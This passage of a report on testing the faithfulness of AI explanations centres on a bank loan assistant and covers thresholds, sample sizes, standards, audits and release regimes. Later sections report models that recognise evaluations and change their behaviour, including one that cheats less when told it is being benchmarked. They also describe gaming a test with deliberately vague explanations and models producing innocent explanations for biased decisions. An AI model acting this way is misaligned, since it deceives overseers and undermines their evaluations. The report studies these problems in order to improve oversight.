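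The findings may be less surprising than they look. *Would this change your answer?* reports that two older Claude models, given descriptions of four behaviours from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper without the causes, included the cause the NLA had suggested in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. An NLA can still help a developer choose between guesses or search thousands of conversations for something odd, but its value in explaining a known behaviour is less clear.

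Inspection thus mainly helped diagnose faults and raise suspicions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report whether any of these findings affected a decision to release a model. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that such evidence should not be decisive.

Outsiders can rarely repeat this work. A bank that pays to use a closed model, for example, can see the text it produces but not its activations. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) propose letting researchers run their own analysis on a provider's secure computers without being able to copy the weights. An auditor could then check a provider's account of its model directly, if the provider agreed or a regulator required it.

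In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set an ambitious target of having interpretability reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. By late 2026 the methods had found some real problems, including the faulty training data, but they were not yet reliable. NLAs still made false claims and did not help predict which changes to a prompt would matter. No published test shows that interpretability methods detect most problems, and such a test would be hard to design because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems.

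The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites a longer estimate, from Amodei, that it will take 5 to 10 years for developers to reliably understand what happens inside their models. It also discusses requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. These disclosures might not be enough to rank companies' efforts, so the memo suggests that NIST could develop standard measures, though it says this may be premature.

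## Setting a pass mark for explanations

A law can require faithful explanations without giving anyone a way to tell whether a particular system complies. To set a usable threshold, the regulator must specify a number, the property being tested, the measure, the test cases, the intended reader and the degree of statistical confidence, because changing any of these can turn a pass into a fail.

Here is a draft for the bank's assistant, based on a test used by Mayne and colleagues, in which AI predictors read an explanation of one answer and forecast the next answer.

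| What the threshold must fix | Draft for the loan assistant |
|---|---|
| Property | Explanations rarely mislead about how the assistant would treat a similar application |
| Measure | Share of explanations after which all five predictors forecast the second recommendation wrongly |
| Inputs | 7,000 pairs of past applications that differ in one or two respects, including the letter's English |
| Reader | A loan officer, with five named AI models standing in |
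| Level | At most 5% |
| Confidence | An assistant whose true rate is 5% passes no more than one time in 20 |

Adding a sixth predictor can lower the score but cannot raise it, because an explanation counts as misleading only if every predictor gets the answer wrong. If a regulator set the pass mark at 5% without fixing the number of predictors, a provider could pass by adding more.

Mayne and colleagues let the tester choose the comparison cases, but warn that the validity of any evaluation "hinges on this choice". If an assistant refused nearly everyone, its recommendations would be easy to predict whatever reasons it gave, so the test needs plenty of pairs of cases that receive different recommendations.

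The AI predictors cost less than the loan officer, but they are not always a good substitute. A model can process two pages of reasons that an officer would skim and an applicant would not finish. But the law may not require a separate test for every kind of applicant. Sovrano and colleagues note that a legal explanation can address an "average" customer and need not suit everyone who receives it.

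### What the draft would do to current models

Mayne and colleagues list rates of highly misleading explanations for ten models, ranging from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. All ten would have failed under a 5% ceiling. Chance in the choice of cases probably does not explain why Gemini 3 Flash exceeded 5%, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.2% to 6.5%.

A ceiling of 10% would have passed eight of the ten models and failed only two very small ones that a bank would be unlikely to choose. Only a narrow range of ceilings is therefore useful for telling these models apart, and the data don't show where in that range an explanation becomes good enough for a refused applicant. The rates are also averages over seven datasets, none about loans. One dataset consists of moral dilemmas, where explanations helped predictors least, so a loan assistant might do better than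 its model's average.

The choice of measure can also decide which models pass. If the regulator set a ceiling of 7% on misleading explanations, Claude Opus 4.5 would pass with 6.4% and GPT-5 nano would fail with 8.4%. If the regulator instead required a Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) of at least 30%, GPT-5 nano would pass with 32.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 would fail with 28.4%. Of the ten models, only Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash would meet both requirements.

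It is hard to settle on a single number because NSG measures how much explanations help on average, while the misleading rate counts the worst failures. An applicant who receives one explanation, and may act on it, has more reason to care about the failures, but a bank's validation team, which reads thousands, might reasonably prefer the average.

### How many cases the test needs

Any score from a sample of cases is only an estimate of the true rate. If *p* is the true rate and *n* the number of independent cases, 95% of scores should fall within about

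margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

of the true rate. For a true rate of 6%, the margin is 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 0.6 points with 7,000. Scores on the smaller test would therefore mostly lie between 4.5% and 7.5%, a range that includes the 5% ceiling. Scores on the larger test would mostly lie between 5.4% and 6.6%, so it can usually tell 6% from 5%.

A regulator must also decide who bears the risk of a wrong result. The simplest rule passes any assistant that gives misleading explanations in 5% or less of the test cases. The draft's rule is stricter because it requires the provider to show that the true rate is below 5%. It allows at most 38 misleading explanations in 1,000 cases (3.8%), or 319 in 7,000 (4.6%). The table shows how often an assistant would pass under each rule.

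| True misleading rate | Simple rule, 1,000 cases | Strict rule, 1,000 cases | Strict rule, 7,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 95% | 41% | 99% |
| 5% | 54% | 4% | 5% |
| 6% | 10% | 0.1% | Almost never |

With 1,000 cases, the simple rule passes one in ten assistants that should fail, and the strict rule fails most assistants with a true rate of 4%, even though they should pass. More cases reduce both errors. The tester needs about 3,700 cases to give an assistant with a true rate of 4% a 90% chance of passing the strict rule.

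These figures hold only if each case adds independent information. A bank with only 1,000 applications might make seven altered versions of each and report 7,000 cases. But if the assistant explains one version badly, it will probably explain the other six badly too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions per application and *ρ* measures how similar their results are. If *ρ* is 0.2, the 7,000 cases are equivalent to only about 3,200 independent ones, and the margin grows from 0.6 to 0.8 points.

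### A pass that hides the letter

A worse problem than sample size is that, under the draft, an assistant could pass even if it misled the predictors in every pair of one kind. Suppose 200 of the 7,000 pairs differ only in the letter's English, and in all of them the assistant blames the debts but changes its recommendation when the English improves. All five predictors would be wrong all 200 times. If the assistant misled them in only 1.5% of the other 6,800 pairs, it would have misled them in 302 pairs in total and would still pass.

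A separate ceiling for the letter pairs would catch this. But with only 200 pairs, the strict rule allows at most four misleading explanations, and a good assistant could easily fail by chance. The tester would need thousands of letter pairs, and as many pairs again for every other influence that needs its own ceiling. The bank can produce letter pairs with little effort by rewriting real letters, but it can't produce pairs for an influence that nobody has thought of.

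### Turning the AI Act into scores

The draft starts from a measure researchers already had, whereas Sovrano and colleagues, writing in April 2026, start from the law and work towards a measure. They score ten post-hoc methods against each of three groups of provisions in the EU's AI Act: Article 86, on explanations for people affected by a decision; Articles 13 and 14, on information for deployers and human oversight; and Article 11 with Annex IV, on technical documentation.

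The scoring has four steps:

1. A legal expert among them works out whom each provision protects, what the explanation must cover and when someone must give it. The team translates this into properties of an explanation, such as stability, and marks each as mandatory, preferable or partly required.
2. They rate every method from 1 to 5 on each of seven properties, using earlier research. ChatGPT produced first estimates, all of which the researchers changed.
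3. They exclude methods that do not fit the provision. A method that explains only single decisions cannot supply general documentation before release, for example.
4. They average the ratings within three categories (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), giving mandatory properties more weight, and then average the categories.

Within a category, the calculation is

category score = Σ(*λ* × rating) / Σ*λ*

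where *λ* is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one, and each rating is first divided by 5.

On their reading, Article 86 requires an explanation to cite only factors that influenced the output, and to cite all of them. If the letter's English helped cause the refusal, an explanation that mentioned only the debts would break the second requirement. They think the article also requires explanations to be stable, brief and somewhat resistant to manipulation. The table shows how four methods fare. The figures for LIME come from applying the formula to the published ratings.

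| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP, which writes if-then rules guided by SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranks first for the other provisions, scoring 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14 and 0.76 for Article 11. Raising or lowering the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change the order. This check does little to test the ratings, which are more doubtful than the weights.

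A score of this kind would make a poor pass mark, as the result for Anchors shows. Anchors has the lowest possible rating for stability, which the researchers consider mandatory under Article 86, yet it comes second overall because its explanations are short and the score is an average. A refused applicant who gets a different reason each time they ask would not accept brevity as compensation, so a threshold would need a minimum for each mandatory property. The formula also divides ratings by 5, so the lowest rating still earns 0.2 and a method with none of the required properties would score above zero.

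SHAP's perfect mark for faithfulness is also hard to reconcile with the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, in which SHAP scores were almost useless for predicting what a model would do after a small change. The mark partly reflects the mathematical rules that SHAP follows.

Sovrano and colleagues warn that their scores do not prove legal compliance. The ratings are meaningful only relative to the ten methods compared, and the results depend on careful use of each method. The framework leaves others to set the minimum for each property. It is most useful as a checklist on which lawyers and engineers must state which properties they think an article requires. It does not cover a language model's self-explanations, which the bank's assistant would produce by default.

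### What technical standards specify

Laws often leave details such as pass marks to technical standards. NIST's four principles of explainable AI are "explanation", "meaningful", "explanation accuracy" and "knowledge limits". Explanation accuracy is close to faithfulness, but the principle as worded sets no level that a system must reach. A provider could endorse all four principles and still choose any pass mark.

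ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), a specification from a European telecommunications standards body, requires documentation before a system runs and logs while it runs. The documentation must state the system's purpose in terms a layperson can follow, where the data comes from and what the data is for, and who is liable for each part. The logs must record enough to show what triggered an event, and should include the time, the software versions and the data involved.

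The same specification requires designers to publish how accurate they expect the system to be, and by what measure. It suggests two measures. *Precision* is the share of the system's picks that are correct, and *recall* is the share of all the correct items that the system picks. In ETSI's example, a program is given 12 dogs and 10 cats and labels eight animals as dogs, but only five of those are dogs. Its precision is 5/8, or 62.5%, and its recall is 5/12, or about 42%.

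The specification sets no minimum for precision or recall, and it applies them to the system's results, not its explanations. They could easily be applied to explanations too. Suppose the assistant cites the applicant's debts and short employment history, and the bank reruns the application and finds that changing either the debts or the letter's English changes the recommendation. One of the two cited factors mattered, so precision is 50%. The explanation cited one of the two factors that mattered, so recall is also 50%. Precision and recall correspond to the two kinds of faithfulness that Sovrano and colleagues find in Article 86, and a standard could set a minimum for each.

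ISO and IEC have published a technical specification on approaches to explainability and a taxonomy of transparency, ISO/IEC 12792, which is also a European standard (ISO/IEC, 2025). The taxonomy is useful for deciding what a provider should document and for whom, but it does not set a pass mark for explanations.

One standard, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2021 as IEEE 7001, does use numbers, grading the transparency of autonomous systems from 0 to 5 for each of several audiences. For ordinary users, the middle grades require a system to explain on request what it has just done and, one grade up, what it would do in a given situation. The grades depend on which kinds of explanation a system offers, so the bank's assistant could earn a middle grade by offering both, even if its answers were false.

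Once the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, a high-risk system that conforms to it is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. A numerical threshold in such a standard would therefore become the pass mark for most providers in practice.

No numerical pass mark exists yet for explanations. The European Parliament's research service reports that CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a plan for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026.

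By October 2026 the standards bodies had produced one harmonised standard, EN 18286, on quality management. They adopted it in July and it took effect in October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, so sources date it differently. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so a provider could have excellent procedures for testing explanations and still choose a lax pass mark.

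The drafts that matter more for explanations are in prEN 18229, a three-part series on logging, transparency and human oversight. In November 2026, VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from a German engineering association, still described the transparency part as a draft. The oversight part was open for public comment until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

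These drafts will probably not settle the applicant's case. The areas listed in the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its request for standards include human oversight and transparency for users of AI systems. In the loan case, those users are the bank and its officers. The list has no separate area for the explanations owed under Article 86 to people affected by a decision.

### Training to the test

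Once a release depends on a score, developers have a reason to train their models to raise it. They can do this by making explanations more faithful, which is welcome, but there are easier ways. For example, Mayne and colleagues have published their question pairs, which lets other researchers check the work but would also let a developer train on the exact test.

The draft threshold penalises an explanation only when all five predictors are wrong, so an assistant could exploit it by learning to write that several factors were finely balanced. Predictors would then disagree, and one lucky guess would save the explanation. If each predictor were wrong 30% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, all five would be wrong in only 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of cases. Real predictors tend to make the same mistakes, so vagueness would help less, but the assistant would still have an incentive to say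 less. Bazzani and Mossing's descriptions of activations became vague in a similar way when they were rewarded for accuracy throughout training.

A second measure, NSG, would catch this trick, because an explanation that leaves predictors guessing does not improve their forecasts and would score near zero. Experiments give some support for using several measures at once, since the models that Cheah and colleagues trained to detect an influence often failed to disclose it in their explanations.

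A provider could also satisfy both measures by simplifying the assistant. If the assistant recommended refusing everyone whose debt payments exceeded 40% of income and ignored everything else, its explanations would be short, true and highly predictive. This would be legitimate, and a refused applicant might even prefer it. But the bank would presumably lose some good customers, so it would want to test how good the recommendations are, as well as the explanations.

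To guard against memorisation, the tester has to keep the test cases secret and also rotate the kinds of influence being tested, because fresh cases of a familiar kind may not be enough. The models that Cheah and colleagues trained on random added words improved little or not at all on biased remarks. A hidden test made of new questions with random words added would have missed that weakness. A bank might test the influence of the letter's English in one round and that of the order of the documents or the name of the applicant's employer in the next.

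Some training carries over to new cases, as it did in *Would this change your answer?*, and a rotating test would help separate these broader gains from narrow ones. Using such a test is better than forbidding providers to train for explanations.

Secrecy does not prevent a provider from passing by trying repeatedly. Under the simple rule with 1,000 cases, an assistant with a true rate of 6% has a one in ten chance of passing. If the provider submits the same assistant ten times, with fresh cases each time, it has about a 65% chance of passing at least once. The strict rule reduces that chance to about 1%. A regulator could also limit the number of attempts or require a second pass on new cases.

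The evidence for these defences is indirect because it comes from small models and from researchers who had no product to sell. A provider with a launch date would look much harder for shortcuts. Secrecy also creates a problem when a provider fails the test, because it will want to see the cases to fix the assistant and check that the tester marked them correctly. The tester could release each set after use and write a new one, but someone would have to pay for several thousand new pairs every time.

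## What can be checked before release and what changes afterwards

A secret, rotating test can estimate how often an assistant's explanations mislead. Of the other promises providers make about explanations, a checker can settle some completely before release and others only within a margin of error. At least one can't be settled by testing any sample of cases.

| Promise about the loan assistant | What a checker can establish before release | How |
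|---|---|---|
| Every refusal carries one of the bank's reason codes | That this will hold for every future refusal | Inspect the software that blocks any other code |
| The instructions warn loan officers about known weaknesses | That the document exists and covers the required points | Read it |
| Explanations mislead in fewer than 5% of cases like those tested | That this is probably true | Run a large enough sample |
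| Recommendations marked 90% confident are right nine times in ten | That this is probably true for similar cases | Compare them with officers' verdicts |
| Each applicant will receive the real reason | Nothing, from samples alone | – |

Konrad and colleagues similarly distinguish formal checks, which are decisive within a specified system, from empirical checks, which yield probabilities. They count test suites as empirical, since even a very large suite is incomplete. A bank can therefore guarantee that the code R01 is valid, but it can only estimate how often it is true. Konrad and colleagues add a class of institutional checks for decisions that affect people's rights and opportunities, such as credit decisions.

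Suppose the assistant misled nobody in 7,000 independent test cases. The true rate at which it misleads applicants could still be about 1 in 2,300, or about 43 in every 100,000 refusals, and the test could not identify those applicants. Once an explanation exists, the bank can investigate it by rerunning that application with the letter rewritten, but it can't do this before release because there is no application to rerun.

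To guarantee before release that the stated reasons will be true, the bank would have to change how the product decides. The model could copy the income and debts from the application form, and ordinary software could apply the 40% limit and print the reason. The stated reason would then always be the rule that produced the refusal. The model might still misread a figure, but the halting English in the letter could not affect the result if the model never saw it.

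### From the provider's test to the bank's product

A test result describes the product as it was when tested. Suppose the provider's assistant passes, and the bank then adds a line to its *system prompt* (the standing instructions that the model reads before each application) telling it to give one reason in under 50 words. An assistant that used to mention both the debts and the letter may now mention only the debts, so the provider's score, though accurate at the time, no longer describes the explanations that applicants read.

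New documents can have a similar effect. If the bank lowers its debt limit from 40% of income to 35%, the assistant should start refusing applicants with debt at 37% of income, and nobody has tested refusals for that group. If the old policy is still in the document library, the assistant might also apply the new limit but still quote the old one.

Fine-tuning changes the model more deeply, because it continues training on the deployer's own examples. A bank might use 20,000 old refusal letters to teach the assistant its house style. Loan officers presumably seldom wrote that an applicant's English had put them off, so the assistant could learn to give financial reasons even when something else had caused its recommendation. Dhoot and colleagues found with OLMo-3 that a later stage of training can make a model's traces reveal less about what influenced its answer.

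Providers also replace the models they host. A bank can ask for a fixed version and run its test applications through any new version before switching. Running the same applications through both versions shows which explanations changed, even if the average stayed the same.

Applicants change as well. A test built from letters that people wrote unaided will include many in halting English. Once most applicants have a chatbot write the letter, halting English will have almost no influence on the assistant's output, and the assistant may start reacting to something that did not vary in the test, such as whether the letter is missing.

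Good results on familiar cases are a weak guide to cases that only look similar. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one that was beyond its abilities. The experiment measured correct answers, not explanations, but there is no obvious reason to expect explanations to be more reliable on such cases. Konrad and colleagues conclude that approval should be given for a particular use, not for a model in general. In the loan case, this means testing the bank's finished product, with its instructions and documents in place, and repeating at least part of the test whenever any of these changes.

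### Models that recognise a test

Even if the bank changes nothing, the assistant may behave differently for a tester than for a loan officer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests frontier models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

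Testers have begun to discount their own results because a model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts by Claude Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.7 to sabotage safety research, but warned that it could not rule out that the models had behaved well because they knew it was a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, saw no egregious misbehaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model remarked so often on being in a test that Apollo thought the results provided little evidence, according to a passage from Anthropic's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

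A model can wonder whether it is being tested without acting on the thought, so the 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently. Anthropic has tried to measure how often suspicion affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of simulated situations, and an AI judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model.

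Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. Without such an estimate, readers cannot correct the test results for the effect. The figures also depend on tools that read activations, and those tools produce errors.

In an informal experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models one task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the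 result holds up, a model update can invalidate a test method that worked on the previous version.

Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

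The assistant's explanation may therefore depend more on its guess about a test's purpose than on whether it suspects a test. It might mention the letter if it guesses that the examiner wants candid reasons, but write only about debts if it guesses that the examiner is checking its knowledge of lending policy. None of these experiments measured explanations of ordinary decisions, so they can't show how large the effect would be for loans.

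The bank can disguise its tests more easily than a safety institute can. Many safety tests stage unusual situations, such as a task with an obvious shortcut, whereas reading loan files is the assistant's everyday work. If the tester sends altered copies of real applications through the bank's usual software, each in a separate conversation, the assistant has very little evidence that any of them is a test. The provider could not easily do this before release because it has neither the bank's software nor its applications.

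### Who checks, and with what access

Each possible checker lacks something that another has.

| Checker | Access | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own staff | Weights, training data and all earlier test results | Have an interest in a pass and don't know the bank's instructions or applicants |
| Bank's validators | The bank's files, instructions and logs, plus queries to the model | Usually can't look inside a model that the bank rents |
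| Accredited private body | Documents, and whatever else the law or a contract grants | Takes its fee from the company it examines |
| Government institute | Often whatever the provider agrees to give | Mostly studies severe risks, not loan decisions |

Providers do the most testing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, simulations of deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods are meant to check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A bank could adapt several of them to test explanations, but a good result on the developer's own tests would not show whether the stated reasons for a refusal were true.

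Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs. With only that ability, auditors must search for failures largely by trial and error, cannot study a system's components separately, and learn little about why a failure occurred. The paper also warns that explanation methods limited to inputs and outputs are often unreliable. It calls for auditors to have "white-box" access (the ability to examine and alter the model's internal workings) and "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own findings.

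How much access an auditor needs to test explanations depends on the question. Queries are enough to measure how often rewriting a letter changes the recommendation, but the auditor also needs the bank's instructions, the retrieved documents and the exact model version. Without them, the auditor would be testing a different product. The auditor would also want to know whether the provider had trained the model on the test questions, which is hard to establish from answers alone.

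White-box access is easier to justify when the model may behave differently because it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this access because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. An auditor with white-box access could try to suppress the internal signs of recognition and see whether the model then gives different reasons.

Applicants might instead try to check the bank from outside by pooling their refusal letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) analysed this idea in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, in which an auditor or a group of users collects many decisions with their explanations and looks for contradictions. Suppose the bank tells one applicant that, for people in similar circumstances, debt payments above 40% of income lead to refusal. A loan to someone in similar circumstances whose payments are 45% of income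 would contradict that.

Such a person is hard to find. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of cases an auditor needs depends on how local the explanations are, meaning how small a share of cases each one covers. The number can become impractically large when cases have many features. As a rough illustration, applicants might be described by ten independent facts, each spread evenly over its range. If an explanation covers only people within a tenth of the range on either side of this applicant on every fact, it covers 0.2¹⁰ of all applicants, or about one in ten million. Even if the bank invented every explanation, the applicants would probably never find a contradiction.

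That obstacle arises because auditors have to wait for suitable cases. If they can make up applications, they can write as many close matches to the disputed one as they need. Permission to run the bank's assistant is therefore far more useful to an auditor than a large archive of refusal letters.

### Proving that the bank computed the explanation as promised

A dishonest bank could show an auditor one model and use another. It could also make decisions with one model and generate explanations from a more presentable one. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prevent both.

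The bank publishes a *commitment* before it receives any applications. This is a string of characters that ties the bank to one set of model weights without revealing them. For each application, the bank returns a decision, a LIME explanation and a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets it show that it performed a calculation correctly on secret data without disclosing the data. If the proof passes the applicant's check, the explanation came from the committed model and the LIME settings fixed in advance.

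The bank also cannot choose which altered copies of the application LIME uses, because the random numbers that generate them depend on both a value the bank fixed beforehand and a value the applicant sends. To save computation, the proof only confirms that the bank's weights are close enough to the best-fitting ones, rather than repeating LIME's search for them.

On a server with 64 processors, a proof for a neural network took up to about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and it was 13 kilobytes in size. Explanations built around a nearby case with the opposite result took longer, at nearly five minutes each. An applicant's phone could probably check the proofs.

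But the models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units and took 14 to 23 facts about a person as input, which implies roughly 500 to 700 weights if each fact is a single number. The other models combined five or six decision trees. A language model with 7 billion weights is about ten million times as large as the largest of those networks. Other researchers have produced proofs for single runs of larger networks, but a LIME explanation in these experiments required 300 runs of the model, and the proof had to cover them all.

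Reducing the computation needed for proofs would not make the explanations faithful. The proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly, but LIME can mislead even then. Yadav and colleagues treat faithfulness and resistance to manipulation as separate conditions that their system does not meet. They point out that a bank could train the committed model to make biased decisions while producing innocent explanations. If the model explained its own decision, a proof could show that it wrote "too much debt" after reading the application, but not that debt was the reason for the decision.

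The commitment may be more useful to the loan applicant than the proof about LIME. If an auditor has tested the committed weights, applicants can later confirm that the bank still uses the model that passed. The bank could still change the instructions or documents it gives the model unnoticed, unless it had to commit to those as well.

### What existing reviews examine

From December 2027, the AI Act will require a *conformity assessment* before a high-risk system goes on the EU market. For credit scoring, the provider does this assessment itself. It checks its quality management, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. Outside assessors mainly deal with some biometric systems and with products that already need outside assessment, such as certain medical devices.

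This assessment checks explanations mostly through documents. The provider must confirm that its instructions contain what Article 13 requires, but does not have to meet a faithfulness score. The Act calls for a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. An update that made the assistant's explanations less faithful might therefore not count as a substantial modification.

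Bank model validation focuses more on how a model works. American supervisors established this approach in 2011 with guidance known as SR 11-7, which told banks to have people independent of a model's developers check that its design was sound, compare its forecasts with actual results and keep monitoring it in use. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 statement on model risk lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when judging a model's complexity.

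A validator can thus object to a model that nobody at the bank can explain. But in this kind of review the validator mainly assesses whether the bank understands the model well enough to rely on it, and could conclude that it does without testing the reasons in individual refusal letters.

In the United States, whether medical software is reviewed before release can depend partly on whether it explains its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the safety and effectiveness of many AI devices for a stated use before they are sold. But under a 2016 law, some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets the doctor independently review the basis for a recommendation and not rely mainly on the software. A convincing but unfaithful explanation would undermine this exemption, because the doctor would be reviewing the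 wrong basis and the FDA would not have examined the software first.

The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a plan of specific future changes with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new review. Evidence from actual use is scarcer. Konrad and colleagues cite a scoping review in which only 9.0% of the documents for FDA-approved AI devices contained a prospective study of the device after it went on the market.

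The US government's vetting of frontier models is the newest and least settled of these regimes. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical think-tank article, describes how it developed. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provided for a voluntary framework and disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

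According to *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), the government imposed controls on Anthropic after another company found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and alerted officials, not after a systematic evaluation. The government later lifted the controls without explaining what had changed. Developers can voluntarily submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Sexton considers its $15 million budget too small for systematic assessments.

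The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have the government license private organisations to verify developers' safety claims. These auditors would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. Sexton objects that the bill does not require anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public.

The publicly known concerns behind this vetting are cyberattacks, weapons and other catastrophic harm. A model could pose none of these risks and still give false reasons for refusing loans. Because the framework is unpublished, a bank can't find out whether it covers explanations.

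AISI's pre-release tests are somewhat closer to the applicant's problem. They measure how well monitors can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable, and some monitors read the agent's reasoning trace as well as its actions. An unfaithful trace would make undesirable behavior harder to catch, so the tests are relevant to faithfulness. But they are designed around misconduct by agents, and the assistant that holds halting English against an applicant may do nothing such a monitor would flag.

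## Whether explanations should be a condition of release

None of the existing reviews makes a product's release depend on whether its explanations are true. A regulator could add that condition, and the bank could then use its assistant on applicants only after the explanations had passed a test.

One argument for requiring explanations before release is that people cannot contest decisions they do not understand. If a bank tells an applicant that she was rejected for her debts, when the model was actually responding to the halting English in her letter, she will appeal about the debts and the bank will never learn about the fault. Górski cites the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families and officials relied on the results without further insight into them.

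This argument supports a right to true reasons, but courts could enforce that right case by case after decisions are made. Testing before release would also protect applicants who never complain because the bank gave them a false but plausible reason. But the condition would have to apply to the bank's product, not to the general model it is built on. Most people may use that model to draft and translate, and they can judge a translation without knowing why the model chose each word.

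### A burden on opaque designs

*Require AGI to be Explainable*, a September 2023 post on the blog Bayesian Investor, argues on other grounds for a requirement, which its author wanted as an alternative to a pause in AI development. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A requirement would place some burden on every developer, but the burden would be greatest for systems that reason in concepts people do not share. The author expects those systems also to be the hardest to align with human intentions, so developers would have a reason to avoid them. The author is not persuaded by the argument from refused loans and suggests that many people who want explanations for them are looking for someone to blame, though that hardly describes the Dutch families.

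The author would have testers change parts of the input and see what changed the answer, rather than ask the AI for its reasons. In the post's example, a system decides whether a photograph of a leather oak shows a bush or a tree. Changing one pixel at a time would produce a list too long to read, so the author asked GPT-4 which features were worth varying. It suggested height, trunk diameter, and the structure of the branches and leaves, while the author had thought of height and species. For a loan, a second AI might likewise propose varying the debts, the income and the letter's English. In *Would this change your answer?*, researchers trained small models to judge such changes, which is a step towards automating the process.

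The method works poorly for the post's other example, asking an AI whether it plans to take over the world. Rewording the question reveals little, because the answer may depend on what the AI believes about its chances of success. Testers would have to find that belief inside the model and change it. The author worries that an AI made to believe it would succeed might then try.

The choice of test would determine whether the burden falls on the right systems. If any plausible paragraph satisfies the regulator, a language model can comply easily, despite being one of the most opaque designs in use. A strict test of faithfulness would favour a scorecard over a language model, as the author hopes. But it might not favour safer language models over riskier ones, since bigger models did not reliably score better beyond a modest size in the tests by Mayne and colleagues.

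The author shares some of these doubts, predicting that a law would either be too broad or have loopholes, and that people would argue endlessly over whether an explanation was adequate. The author also expects the slowdown in AI progress to be only "modestly connected to how risky AI is", and ends the post with what they call a lukewarm endorsement.

### Using a model that people can read

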